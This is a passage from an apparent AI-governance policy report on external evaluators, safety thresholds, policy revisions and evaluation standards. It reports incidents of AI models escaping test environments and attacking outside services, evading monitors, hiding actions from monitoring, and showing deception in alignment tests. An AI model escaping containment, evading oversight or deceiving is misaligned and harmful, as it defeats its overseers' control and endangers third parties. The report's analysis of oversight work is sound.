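Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers disagreed and were uncertain. Brinsa writes that "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment supported the estimate of about two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted version, went further and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold.

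Counting votes is a poor way to settle a disagreement like this when one mistake is much worse than the other. In a hypothetical example, five equally credible assessors put the chance of danger at 1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. If the company should act above 2%, three would vote against acting. But their average estimate is 7.6%, so the company should act. A panel should therefore report its members' probabilities as well as the majority view.

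The burden of proof matters in judging METR's main estimate. If we read its 95% interval as a range of probabilities, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more, which would neither prove a doubling nor rule one out. Cotra reports that, in the week METR published, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Crossing this threshold does not itself cause a catastrophe, so *M* here is mainly the harm from starting to prepare too late. But some responses, such as an outside review, are also cheap, so a company can reasonably start them at a much lower probability than it would need to justify stopping development.

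### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR disclosed that it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed public account of how to make AI research faster could help rivals do the same.

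Readers still have to rely heavily on METR's word because of the redactions. These cover the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, according to Cotra, and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This may be its most important finding for the coming year, but outsiders cannot examine the argument behind it.

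Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published index. That may be right, although METR found much of that evidence ambiguous too.

METR did negotiate the right to freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore at least tell which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. METR used its independence to criticize Anthropic's public August report, which it said "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani).

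### Who gets to judge

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company's staff may already have used the model for months. The danger can also depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, says pre-release tests could not have caught problems like the breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it arose much earlier in development.

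Anthropic and OpenAI have begun placing outside evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic also has a separate procedure for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Anthropic's external review | METR staff at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | Anthropic, after consulting its board and with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | OpenAI |
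| What do they see? | The private Risk Report, with redactions only for legal reasons | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Material within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who may redact? | Reviewers must leave out confidential information | Anthropic, within narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who may publish? | The reviewers | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | The assessors, though OpenAI may request a delay |
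| Who can stop a release? | Only Anthropic | Only Anthropic | Only OpenAI |

Anthropic's external reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. They have 30 days to comment on the quality of the reasoning, note any disagreements, and say whether the redactions are justified.

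The rules are weaker on when a review has to happen. Anthropic must commission one if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. In a doubtful case, the company can conclude that the model has not, and is then not required to get a second opinion on that conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close this gap, since it can request a review at any time. It would be simpler to require a review whenever Anthropic cannot confidently rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

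The review can also come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer approve the Risk Report before it goes to the board and the trust, and the outside reviewers receive it within a week of that. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the outside review before the board and trust see the report.

The embedded METR team has much closer contact. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement in October, after companies had promised in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues,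 and compares them to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks.

The new terms let Anthropic require redactions only in specified categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. On paper, this is clearly better than the earlier right to remove anything that was not public, but its practical value will depend on whether METR can publish more of its most informative evidence next time. The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look slightly better than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose its inspectors or send them away.

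OpenAI's programme is more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

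OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily.

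A narrow scope has some advantages. An assessor with six weeks and one well-defined question may produce a more useful answer than one with no particular task. But the company could use a narrow scope to steer assessors away from the question that matters most. Apollo has some protection against this because OpenAI has agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI keeps an important area out of scope, Apollo can at least tell people that it did not look there.

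None of these evaluators can stop a release, and there are arguments for leaving it that way for now. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, and METR already works inside both companies, so one mistaken method could affect both. A company might also not invite back an evaluator that blocked a profitable product, although even without a veto, an evaluator can lose its access for publishing unwelcome findings. Anthropic's own policy says that the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

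A smaller change would be to have an outside evaluator decide whether the evidence rules out a crossed threshold, while the company decides how to respond within its published commitments. Companies now make both decisions themselves. The five American regulatory programmes that practised planned adaptation similarly separated assessing evidence from changing rules. If the evaluator could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed, the company would have to treat it as crossed. The company could still argue about the right response, but it could no longer avoid responding by resolving the doubt in its own favour.

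## Acting on a crossed threshold and revising the commitments

Once a company accepts that a model has crossed a threshold, or that it cannot rule this out, it has to respond. The table lists the main responses roughly in order of cost.

| Response | What to prepare beforehand | What should permit the company to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Harder tests, and outside testers already under contract | Results that rule the danger out |
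| Added safeguards | Filters, monitoring and security that engineers have already built and tried | Proof that the model lacks the ability, or that a cheaper safeguard works as well |
| Restricted access | A list of vetted users and a way to cut them off | Attack tests showing that ordinary users cannot misuse the model |
| Delayed release | Customer contracts and budgets that can survive a delay | A fix for the fault, and clean results on both old and new tests |
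| Halted training | A stop mechanism that staff have rehearsed, and a list of the runs it covers | A known cause, a fix, and failed attempts by outsiders to repeat the incident |

The order is only rough, because a short halt can cost less than a permanent safeguard. Suppose a company spends $100 million a month on computers to train and run its newest models. Monitoring that adds 20% to that bill would cost $240 million a year, while leaving the computers idle for two weeks would waste about $46 million. If the company resists a halt, it is probably more worried about its rivals than about the computing bill.

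More testing is the response a company can most easily misuse, because it lets the company put off a decision. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Extra testing therefore needs an end date, and the safeguards should be in place until then.

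Evidence for resuming work should concern the fault that caused the halt. For example, a model might escape from its sealed environment, after which engineers fix the gap and 300 new escape attempts fail. Even if those attempts are independent and as skilful as the model's own, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 would succeed. If the model tried to escape during each of 10,000 tasks a day, that could still mean 100 escapes a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures, so testers need to automate the attacks.

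### Anthropic's activation of stronger protections

Anthropic used the second response in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, including stronger security and automatic filters, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not established that it did.

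Anthropic calls this a precautionary approach, but its own rules left it little choice. They required it to show that each model was far enough below the thresholds, and it could not do so for Opus 4. The main thing it could decide was when to stop looking for more evidence.

Anthropic was able to activate the ASL-3 protections because it had prepared for them. It had published its plans seven months earlier, including layered filters on users' requests and the model's answers. But on 14 May 2025, about a week before the activation, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor and may have been right about the risk, but the change would have been easier to trust if it had come six months earlier.

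### OpenAI's pauses and withheld model

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then resumed them one at a time under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

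On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, points out that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause. But the dates suggest that the July incident caused the two-week pause. If the two weeks were over when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, they began by 4 August, at least three days before the finding about Astra. OpenAI responded to that finding by adding monitoring whenever Astra used tools, but continued some of Astra's training under tighter security.

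OpenAI could argue that it complied, because it had set stricter rules for Astra by the time of the announcement. This shows a weakness in the wording, which a company can satisfy by specifying a safeguard without building it. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI decides whether they do.

The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, initially giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Some of the evidence for release was impressive. In simulations based on the July incident, the previous model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

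Other evidence was weaker. When testers used tricks to get hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. If an attacker had ten independent tricks that each worked 8.5% of the time, at least one would get past the model's refusals 59% of the time, so OpenAI still needed its separate filters and monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. This makes good test results harder to interpret, because monitors would be less likely to catch a model that behaved well only because it was being tested.

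A second halt followed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI had said in August that staff were expected to pause any activity behind a highest-priority alert they could not dismiss within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, the run continued for about five times as long as it should have.

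OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, and this time it stated conditions for resuming. It would validate its fixes, complete more adversarial tests and replace the escaped model's run with a fresh one. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October without internet access.

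These were sensible conditions, but OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met them. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

OpenAI has since built a faster stop mechanism. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The faster manual stop would not have helped much in September, when a person knew about the alert and the run still continued for hours. The automatic stop would have helped if it worked, so OpenAI should test it regularly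 by triggering it on live runs.

At the end of September, OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) says internal researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, showing more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

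The table separates what the written rules required in the four cases from what each company decided at the time.

| Case | Required by a written rule | Decided at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 protections, once it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold | When to stop looking for evidence, and a narrower security standard |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | A halt at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards | The two-week pause, which runs it covered and when each could restart |
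| OpenAI, September 2026 | A pause of the run itself, if staff could not dismiss a serious alert | The wider halt and the conditions for ending it |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model had High or Critical abilities | The decision that its results were not good enough |

To its credit, OpenAI did more in September than its written rules required. But it was improvising, and a company under more pressure could do less next time without breaking any rule. Both halts would have been a good basis for a written commitment, such as "any escape to the internet stops all training with tools until an outside team has checked the fix."

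### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed the strongest written response it had. Under version 2.2, it was to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. GovAI lists what changed:

- **Pausing:** Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause.
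- **Security:** protection against theft by states became a recommendation to the whole industry.
- **Automated research:** one threshold replaced two. Anthropic no longer promised a written case, at the lower level, that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals.
- **Reporting:** Anthropic added regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which it described as non-binding.

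It kept its existing ASL-3 protections. The change mainly affected what it would have to do for more capable models.

Anthropic's case for the rewrite starts from a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones take the lead and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to meet some of the old requirements. It cited a RAND report, which found that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone.

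The argument about competition is sound for long pauses but much weaker for short ones. In an example with invented figures, all the risk comes from whichever company leads. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if a careful company leads, 1% if it leads with extra safeguards, and 5% if a careless rival leads. Without a pause, the careful company has a 60% chance of leading, so the overall risk is 3.2%. Pausing to add the safeguards lowers the overall risk as long as the company's chance of leading stays above 45%. A two-week pause would rarely reduce that chance by 15 percentage points, but an open-ended one easily could.

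Later events are consistent with this. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing its first pause, and Anthropic itself chose a six-week delay in November. The collective-action argument therefore supports dropping an open-ended promise to stop, especially where the missing safeguard depends on a government, but not dropping every promise to pause. A promise to delay for a fixed period of several weeks could have replaced the old one.

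Anthropic also did not change its position when OpenAI announced its August pause. Days earlier, Anthropic had pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to slow down while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic may have been right, since the two companies had different safeguards, but the case shows that restraint by one competitor does not automatically lead to restraint by another. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff in September, although rivals might be hard to persuade. Legal risk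 also makes coordination harder, and TechSpot links the companies' calls for a slowdown to an antitrust lawsuit. GovAI replied to Anthropic that a company that believes in the collective-action problem should press harder for regulation.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Some critics accused Anthropic of making its promise look more binding than it was. The company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection, but a footnote contained an escape clause. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

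There is little evidence that Anthropic broke a promise in the strict sense. It had always said it would revise the policy, and nobody has shown that the old text required a pause that Anthropic refused to make. The complaint that Anthropic was unreliable is stronger. Employees and governments could have relied on the promise for more than two years, and Anthropic withdrew it before it had ever led to a pause. Anthropic had also said that if it used the escape clause, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. By rewriting the policy, it avoided having to use the clause.

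The timing makes the complaint more serious. Version 3.0 removed the threshold for entry-level AI research two weeks after Anthropic had admitted how hard it was to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. Anthropic did not conceal this difficulty, but it removed a limit just as its models were approaching it.

GovAI's researchers were rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause in any case, and saw three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third. They left out a fourth option, replacing the promise with a smaller one that Anthropic could keep. GovAI suggests several such promises, including minimum staffing for safety goals and a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability.

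GovAI also reports Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so could have forced it to pause. Later events partly support this. Anthropic did eventually declare that it had met its threshold for automated research, though possibly months late. That threshold is close to the highest one for AI research in version 2.2, and crossing the older one would have called for either a pause or stronger safeguards that Anthropic had never fully defined. Companies will more readily declare a threshold crossed when the declaration has few consequences, but it is then less useful to everyone else.

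### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Embryo researchers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines. At about 14 days, the embryo can no longer split into twins, and the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks the body's future head-to-tail axis. The limit was also a compromise between people who disagreed deeply about the moral status of embryos, and a limit set in days is easy to check.

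For decades the limit barely constrained researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It called for public discussion in each country and said that specialist reviewers could consider such work where the law allowed it and the public broadly supported it. It did not propose a new time limit.

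By 2021, the possible benefit of research past the limit had grown, because scientists could now hope to study a stage of development at which many pregnancies fail. The biology behind the limit had not changed, but a larger possible benefit is a legitimate reason to reopen a compromise that weighed benefits against moral objections. However, the society represents people who want to do this research, and critics objected that it had removed a clear limit without offering another.

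The society's decision didn't settle the matter in Britain, where the limit is set by law and only Parliament can change it. Britain's fertility regulator recommended a 28-day limit in 2024. The law also largely solves the collective-action problem within the country, since a laboratory that stops at day 14 knows that its British competitors must stop too. AI companies have no such assurance about their rivals, and checking an AI threshold takes more than counting days.

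### Learning or giving way

People scrutinize a limit when it starts to constrain them, so revising it at that point does not by itself prove bad faith. A better test is whether the people revising it have learned something that those who set it did not know. That the limit has become harder to keep does not count, because those who set it knew it would eventually stop someone.

By this test, version 3.0 rests partly on learning, because Anthropic discovered that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. But it already knew about competition. The escape clause had covered reckless rivals since 2023, so the original drafters had considered the problem and chosen to start from strong safeguards anyway.

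The direction of past changes is another clue to whether evidence drove them. The EPA's air-quality reviews tightened some standards and relaxed others, as one would expect if evidence drove the changes. Anthropic has also tightened some commitments and loosened others. It tightened them by adding a weapons threshold in March 2025 and by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers in April 2026. But most of the tightening concerns definitions and oversight, while several of the commitments it loosened, on pausing and on security against insiders and states, would have been expensive to keep.

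### Safeguards for revising a commitment

Each of these episodes suggests a way to make revisions more trustworthy. The table shows how far organisations already use them.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the reasons before the change | Outsiders can object only after the decision | Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 on the day it took effect |
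| Publish a marked-up text | Readers miss a deletion | Anthropic lists marked-up texts for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0 |
| Require approval from someone the rule does not bind | A company excuses itself | Parliament must approve changes to Britain's embryo limit; Anthropic's board only has to consult the trust |
| Wait before loosening | A company changes the rule for a model it is already testing | The 1998 computer export law required six months; version 3.0 had no wait |
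| Make tightening easier than loosening | Commitments weaken one exception at a time | Anthropic may pause when its policy does not require it, but changes to the policy need the same approval in either direction |

California's SB 53 only partly covers the first safeguard. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it can make the change before explaining it.

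A marked-up text of version 3.0 would have been hard to read because Anthropic rewrote the whole document. A company that does this should publish a list of its old commitments and say whether it has kept, changed or dropped each one. GovAI's researchers had to put together much of that comparison themselves.

Version 3.0 also gives some idea of how long a waiting period should be. After its release, readers noticed two ambiguous passages. In one, the threshold for automated research could have referred to either researchers' productivity or overall AI progress. Anthropic corrected both passages in version 3.1, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect. A 60-day wait would have let Anthropic fix them before the policy applied to anything. The wait would also have kept the old threshold for entry-level research in force for any model that Anthropic finished testing during that time.

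Waiting to loosen rules kept officials enforcing outdated limits on computer exports. A shorter delay reduces this problem, and an independent body could be allowed to waive the delay when the old rule is clearly causing harm. Tightening should need no delay, because two months of needless caution usually does much less harm than two months without a safeguard that turns out to be needed.

The rules for loosening a commitment work only if people can tell which changes loosen it, which is hard because companies often add and remove things at the same time. A workable definition is that a change loosens the policy if it would allow any model or activity that the old text would have stopped. Under that definition, the insider amendment of May 2025 would count as loosening, and so would Version 3.0, even if its new reports are useful.

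## Writing evaluation standards that can be revised

A company can change its own testing rules at any time, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare its results with anyone else's. An evaluation standard is an agreed document on how to run, report or interpret evaluations. It gives companies, testers and regulators the same rules, but it changes slowly because many organisations have to agree.

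### How committees make a formal standard

ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations, jointly produce most formal international standards for computing. A committee votes on whether to begin a standard, then experts write drafts and the committee comments on them. National members then have 12 weeks to vote on a nearly finished text. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the comments lead to technical changes, a final eight-week vote follows.

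The whole process usually takes about three years, although a committee can choose an 18-month track. Members review each standard at least every five years.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, work in much the same way, with a public enquiry followed by a formal vote. The European Commission requests some of their standards to support particular laws. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it reviews the published text of such a standard before submitting it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

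The table compares these periods with the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Process | Duration | New models in that time, at one every 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Public enquiry | 12 weeks | 1 |
| ISO's 18-month track | 18 months | 7 |
| Typical ISO standard | 3 years | 14 |
| Longest gap between ISO reviews | 5 years | 24 |

That is the pace of one developer, so the industry as a whole releases models more often. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times in three years. Models might handle one-hour tasks when a committee began work, but their successors would handle 1,000-hour tasks by the time it published. Any test tasks the committee chose at the start would be useless by then.

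The votes and comment periods that cause the delays also catch mistakes and give people outside the AI companies a say. ISO has a quicker type of document, the publicly available specification, which needs only a simple majority of the committee and lasts at most six years. That format is better suited to a new testing method because it expires without a vote.

### Europe's late AI standards

The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or law enforcement. According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026. The main high-risk duties were due to begin that month, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

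In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish the work by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to complete the six most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry went well, and to deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but a flaw that someone reports during the enquiry could remain in the standard until the next version.

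CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July 2026. The final vote to approve it had closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, 41 months after the original request. The risk management standard is further behind. Its draft went out for enquiry only in May 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

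Legislators responded by postponing the duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July, cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Key deadlines were extended by up to two years, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox.

Under the Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, most high-risk duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the delay was 12 months and the final date was 2 August 2028. The final dates were essential to this staged commitment because, without them, companies with experts on the standards committees could have delayed their own legal duties by working slowly.

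These standards are not designed for testing frontier models. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, documents and controls its work. This is a sensible subject for a formal standard because good record-keeping doesn't change with every new model. CEN and CENELEC declared that EN 18286 "changes everything", which is an overstatement. For frontier models, developers can still use the EU's Code of Practice.

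### Separating the law, the standard and the protocol

Drafters can avoid much of the delay by putting the parts that change quickly in a separate document. A law sets the aim, a standard defines valid evidence, and a protocol names the tasks and tools. Legislators might amend the law once a decade and a committee might revise the standard every three years, while a testing institute could update the protocol every few months.

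Drafters can decide where a clause belongs by asking whether it would still make sense if models became ten times more capable. The table sorts some invented clauses.

| Clause | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, a developer must show that its model will not substantially help a non-expert make a biological weapon. | Law | The aim stays the same however capable models become. |
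| A developer that hides a failed test must pay a fine. | Law | Only legislators should create penalties. |
| Testers must give the model the tools and time that a well-funded attacker could obtain. | Standard | The principle lasts, although the tools change. |
| Testers must report the margin of error and every abandoned test run. | Standard | Readers need this to judge any test. |
| Testers use task set 7, with a web browser and 50 million tokens per attempt. | Protocol | This could be out of date within months. |
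| A score of 60% on task set 7 triggers the safeguards. | Protocol | The number means nothing without the task set. |

Compute thresholds are a harder case because they go out of date quickly but also determine who has legal duties, which is normally a matter for legislators. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law, while California's legislators kept the power to change their state's threshold.

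Protocols can appear quickly because they don't need an international vote. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes an example from October. Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark intended to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI, the part of NIST that works on AI testing. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. The arrangement may work well, but it shows why a standard should also specify who may write the protocols.

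Another danger of this design is that whoever chooses the tasks can weaken the law without changing its text, by choosing tasks that miss the dangerous ability. The standard should therefore require the protocol's owner to publish evidence that the tasks measure what the law is meant to address, and to answer anyone who challenges that evidence.

### Citing the current version

A dated reference to a standard in a law, such as "version 3 of the protocol", applies only to that version. If the reference is undated, it applies to whichever version is current.

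Suppose a protocol's owner revises it every six months, and officials need 18 months to amend a regulation that cites a specific version. If they start work when version 3 appears, version 6 will be out when their amendment takes effect. They would not need to amend the regulation for each new version if it used an undated reference, which always refers to the latest one.

American federal regulations use dated references. When an agency incorporates an outside publication into a rule, the rule covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved, not later revisions. As a result, workplace safety rules kept citing 1960s industry standards for decades.

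The argument for dated references is that undated ones let private bodies make law. If a law requires companies to follow the current version of a standard, an unelected committee can change their legal duties by revising it. The committee's members may work for those companies, and the public may have to pay to read the standard. The EU's Court of Justice has recognised some of these concerns. It held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest required access to four of them on toy safety.

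Similar concerns have come up over AI. A complainant to the European Ombudsman, who was preparing a report on AI standardisation, had questioned the Commission in January 2025 about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. In their October 2025 announcement, CEN and CENELEC replied to criticism of this kind by describing the committee's participation as the widest ever in European AI standardisation and mentioning a task group on inclusiveness. Wide participation is valuable, but less so if a small group finishes the most delayed drafts.

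The EU's procedure is a reasonable compromise for standards because a public authority checks each text before it has legal effect. For EN 18286, this check took about three months after adoption. That would be too long for a protocol that changes twice a year, but legislators could let each new protocol take effect automatically unless the regulator objects within 30 days. An elected government would keep control, and a slow official could not hold up an urgent update by failing to act.

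### Car tests that get harder

Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars, has been revising its tests since 1997. The law sets separate minimum requirements for selling a car, so Euro NCAP can set stricter standards without keeping any car off the market.

When Euro NCAP published its first results, carmakers complained that the criteria were so strict that no car could earn four stars. A Volvo did so five months later, and in 2001 a Renault became the first car to earn five. Euro NCAP has since added tests for dangers such as hitting pedestrians, and for technology such as automatic braking. It publishes its plans years ahead and now revises the main rating every three years, so manufacturers can design for the next version before it applies.

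When a test gets harder, old and new ratings can't be compared directly. The Fiat Punto earned five stars from Euro NCAP in 2005 and none in 2017, mostly because the car had not kept up with stricter tests. Euro NCAP shows the year of each rating and marks old ones as expired. AI developers could similarly publish every score with the version and date of the test.

Manufacturers also design narrowly for the tests they expect. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation that runs similar tests, repeated one of its frontal crash tests on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did equally well.

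Announcing a test in advance is a bigger problem for AI than for cars. A carmaker has to fit better brakes to prepare for a braking test, but a developer that knows the exact questions can train a model on the answers. Testers should therefore announce which abilities they will measure and when the new version of the test will start, but keep the tasks private.

### Retiring cryptographic methods

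NIST has a long record of withdrawing methods that many organisations rely on. It recommends methods for encrypting and signing data, and warns users years before one stops being acceptable. Its guidance gives each method a status, and the same statuses would work for AI tests.

| Status | Meaning in cryptography | Equivalent for an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | People may use the method freely. | Testers may use it to compare leading models. |
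| Deprecated | People may use it but must accept some risk. | Testers may use it with a warning that the top scores are bunching together. |
| Legacy use | People may use it only on data they protected earlier. | Testers may use it only to clear weaker models or check old results. |
| Disallowed | Nobody may use it for the stated purpose. | The tasks have leaked or the answer key is badly wrong. |

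NIST usually tries to have a replacement ready before it retires a standard. In August 2024, it published three cryptographic standards designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Three months later, it issued a draft timetable for retiring the older methods they would replace. The draft proposed deprecating the weaker versions after 2030 and disallowing every version after 2035.

Long notice helps organisations with equipment that is hard to replace, but it can leave a broken method in use for years. SHA-1 produces a short "fingerprint" of a file, which people use to check whether anyone has altered the file. In 2017, researchers created two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. NIST had already stopped allowing SHA-1 for most new digital signatures, but in 2022 the agency gave users until the end of 2030 to remove it completely.

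AI testers need a faster way to withdraw tests in an emergency. If the best models have become too good for a test, giving a few months' notice before withdrawing it does little harm. But if the answers have leaked, the test should lose its status immediately, even if no replacement is ready.

### Standards in the United States

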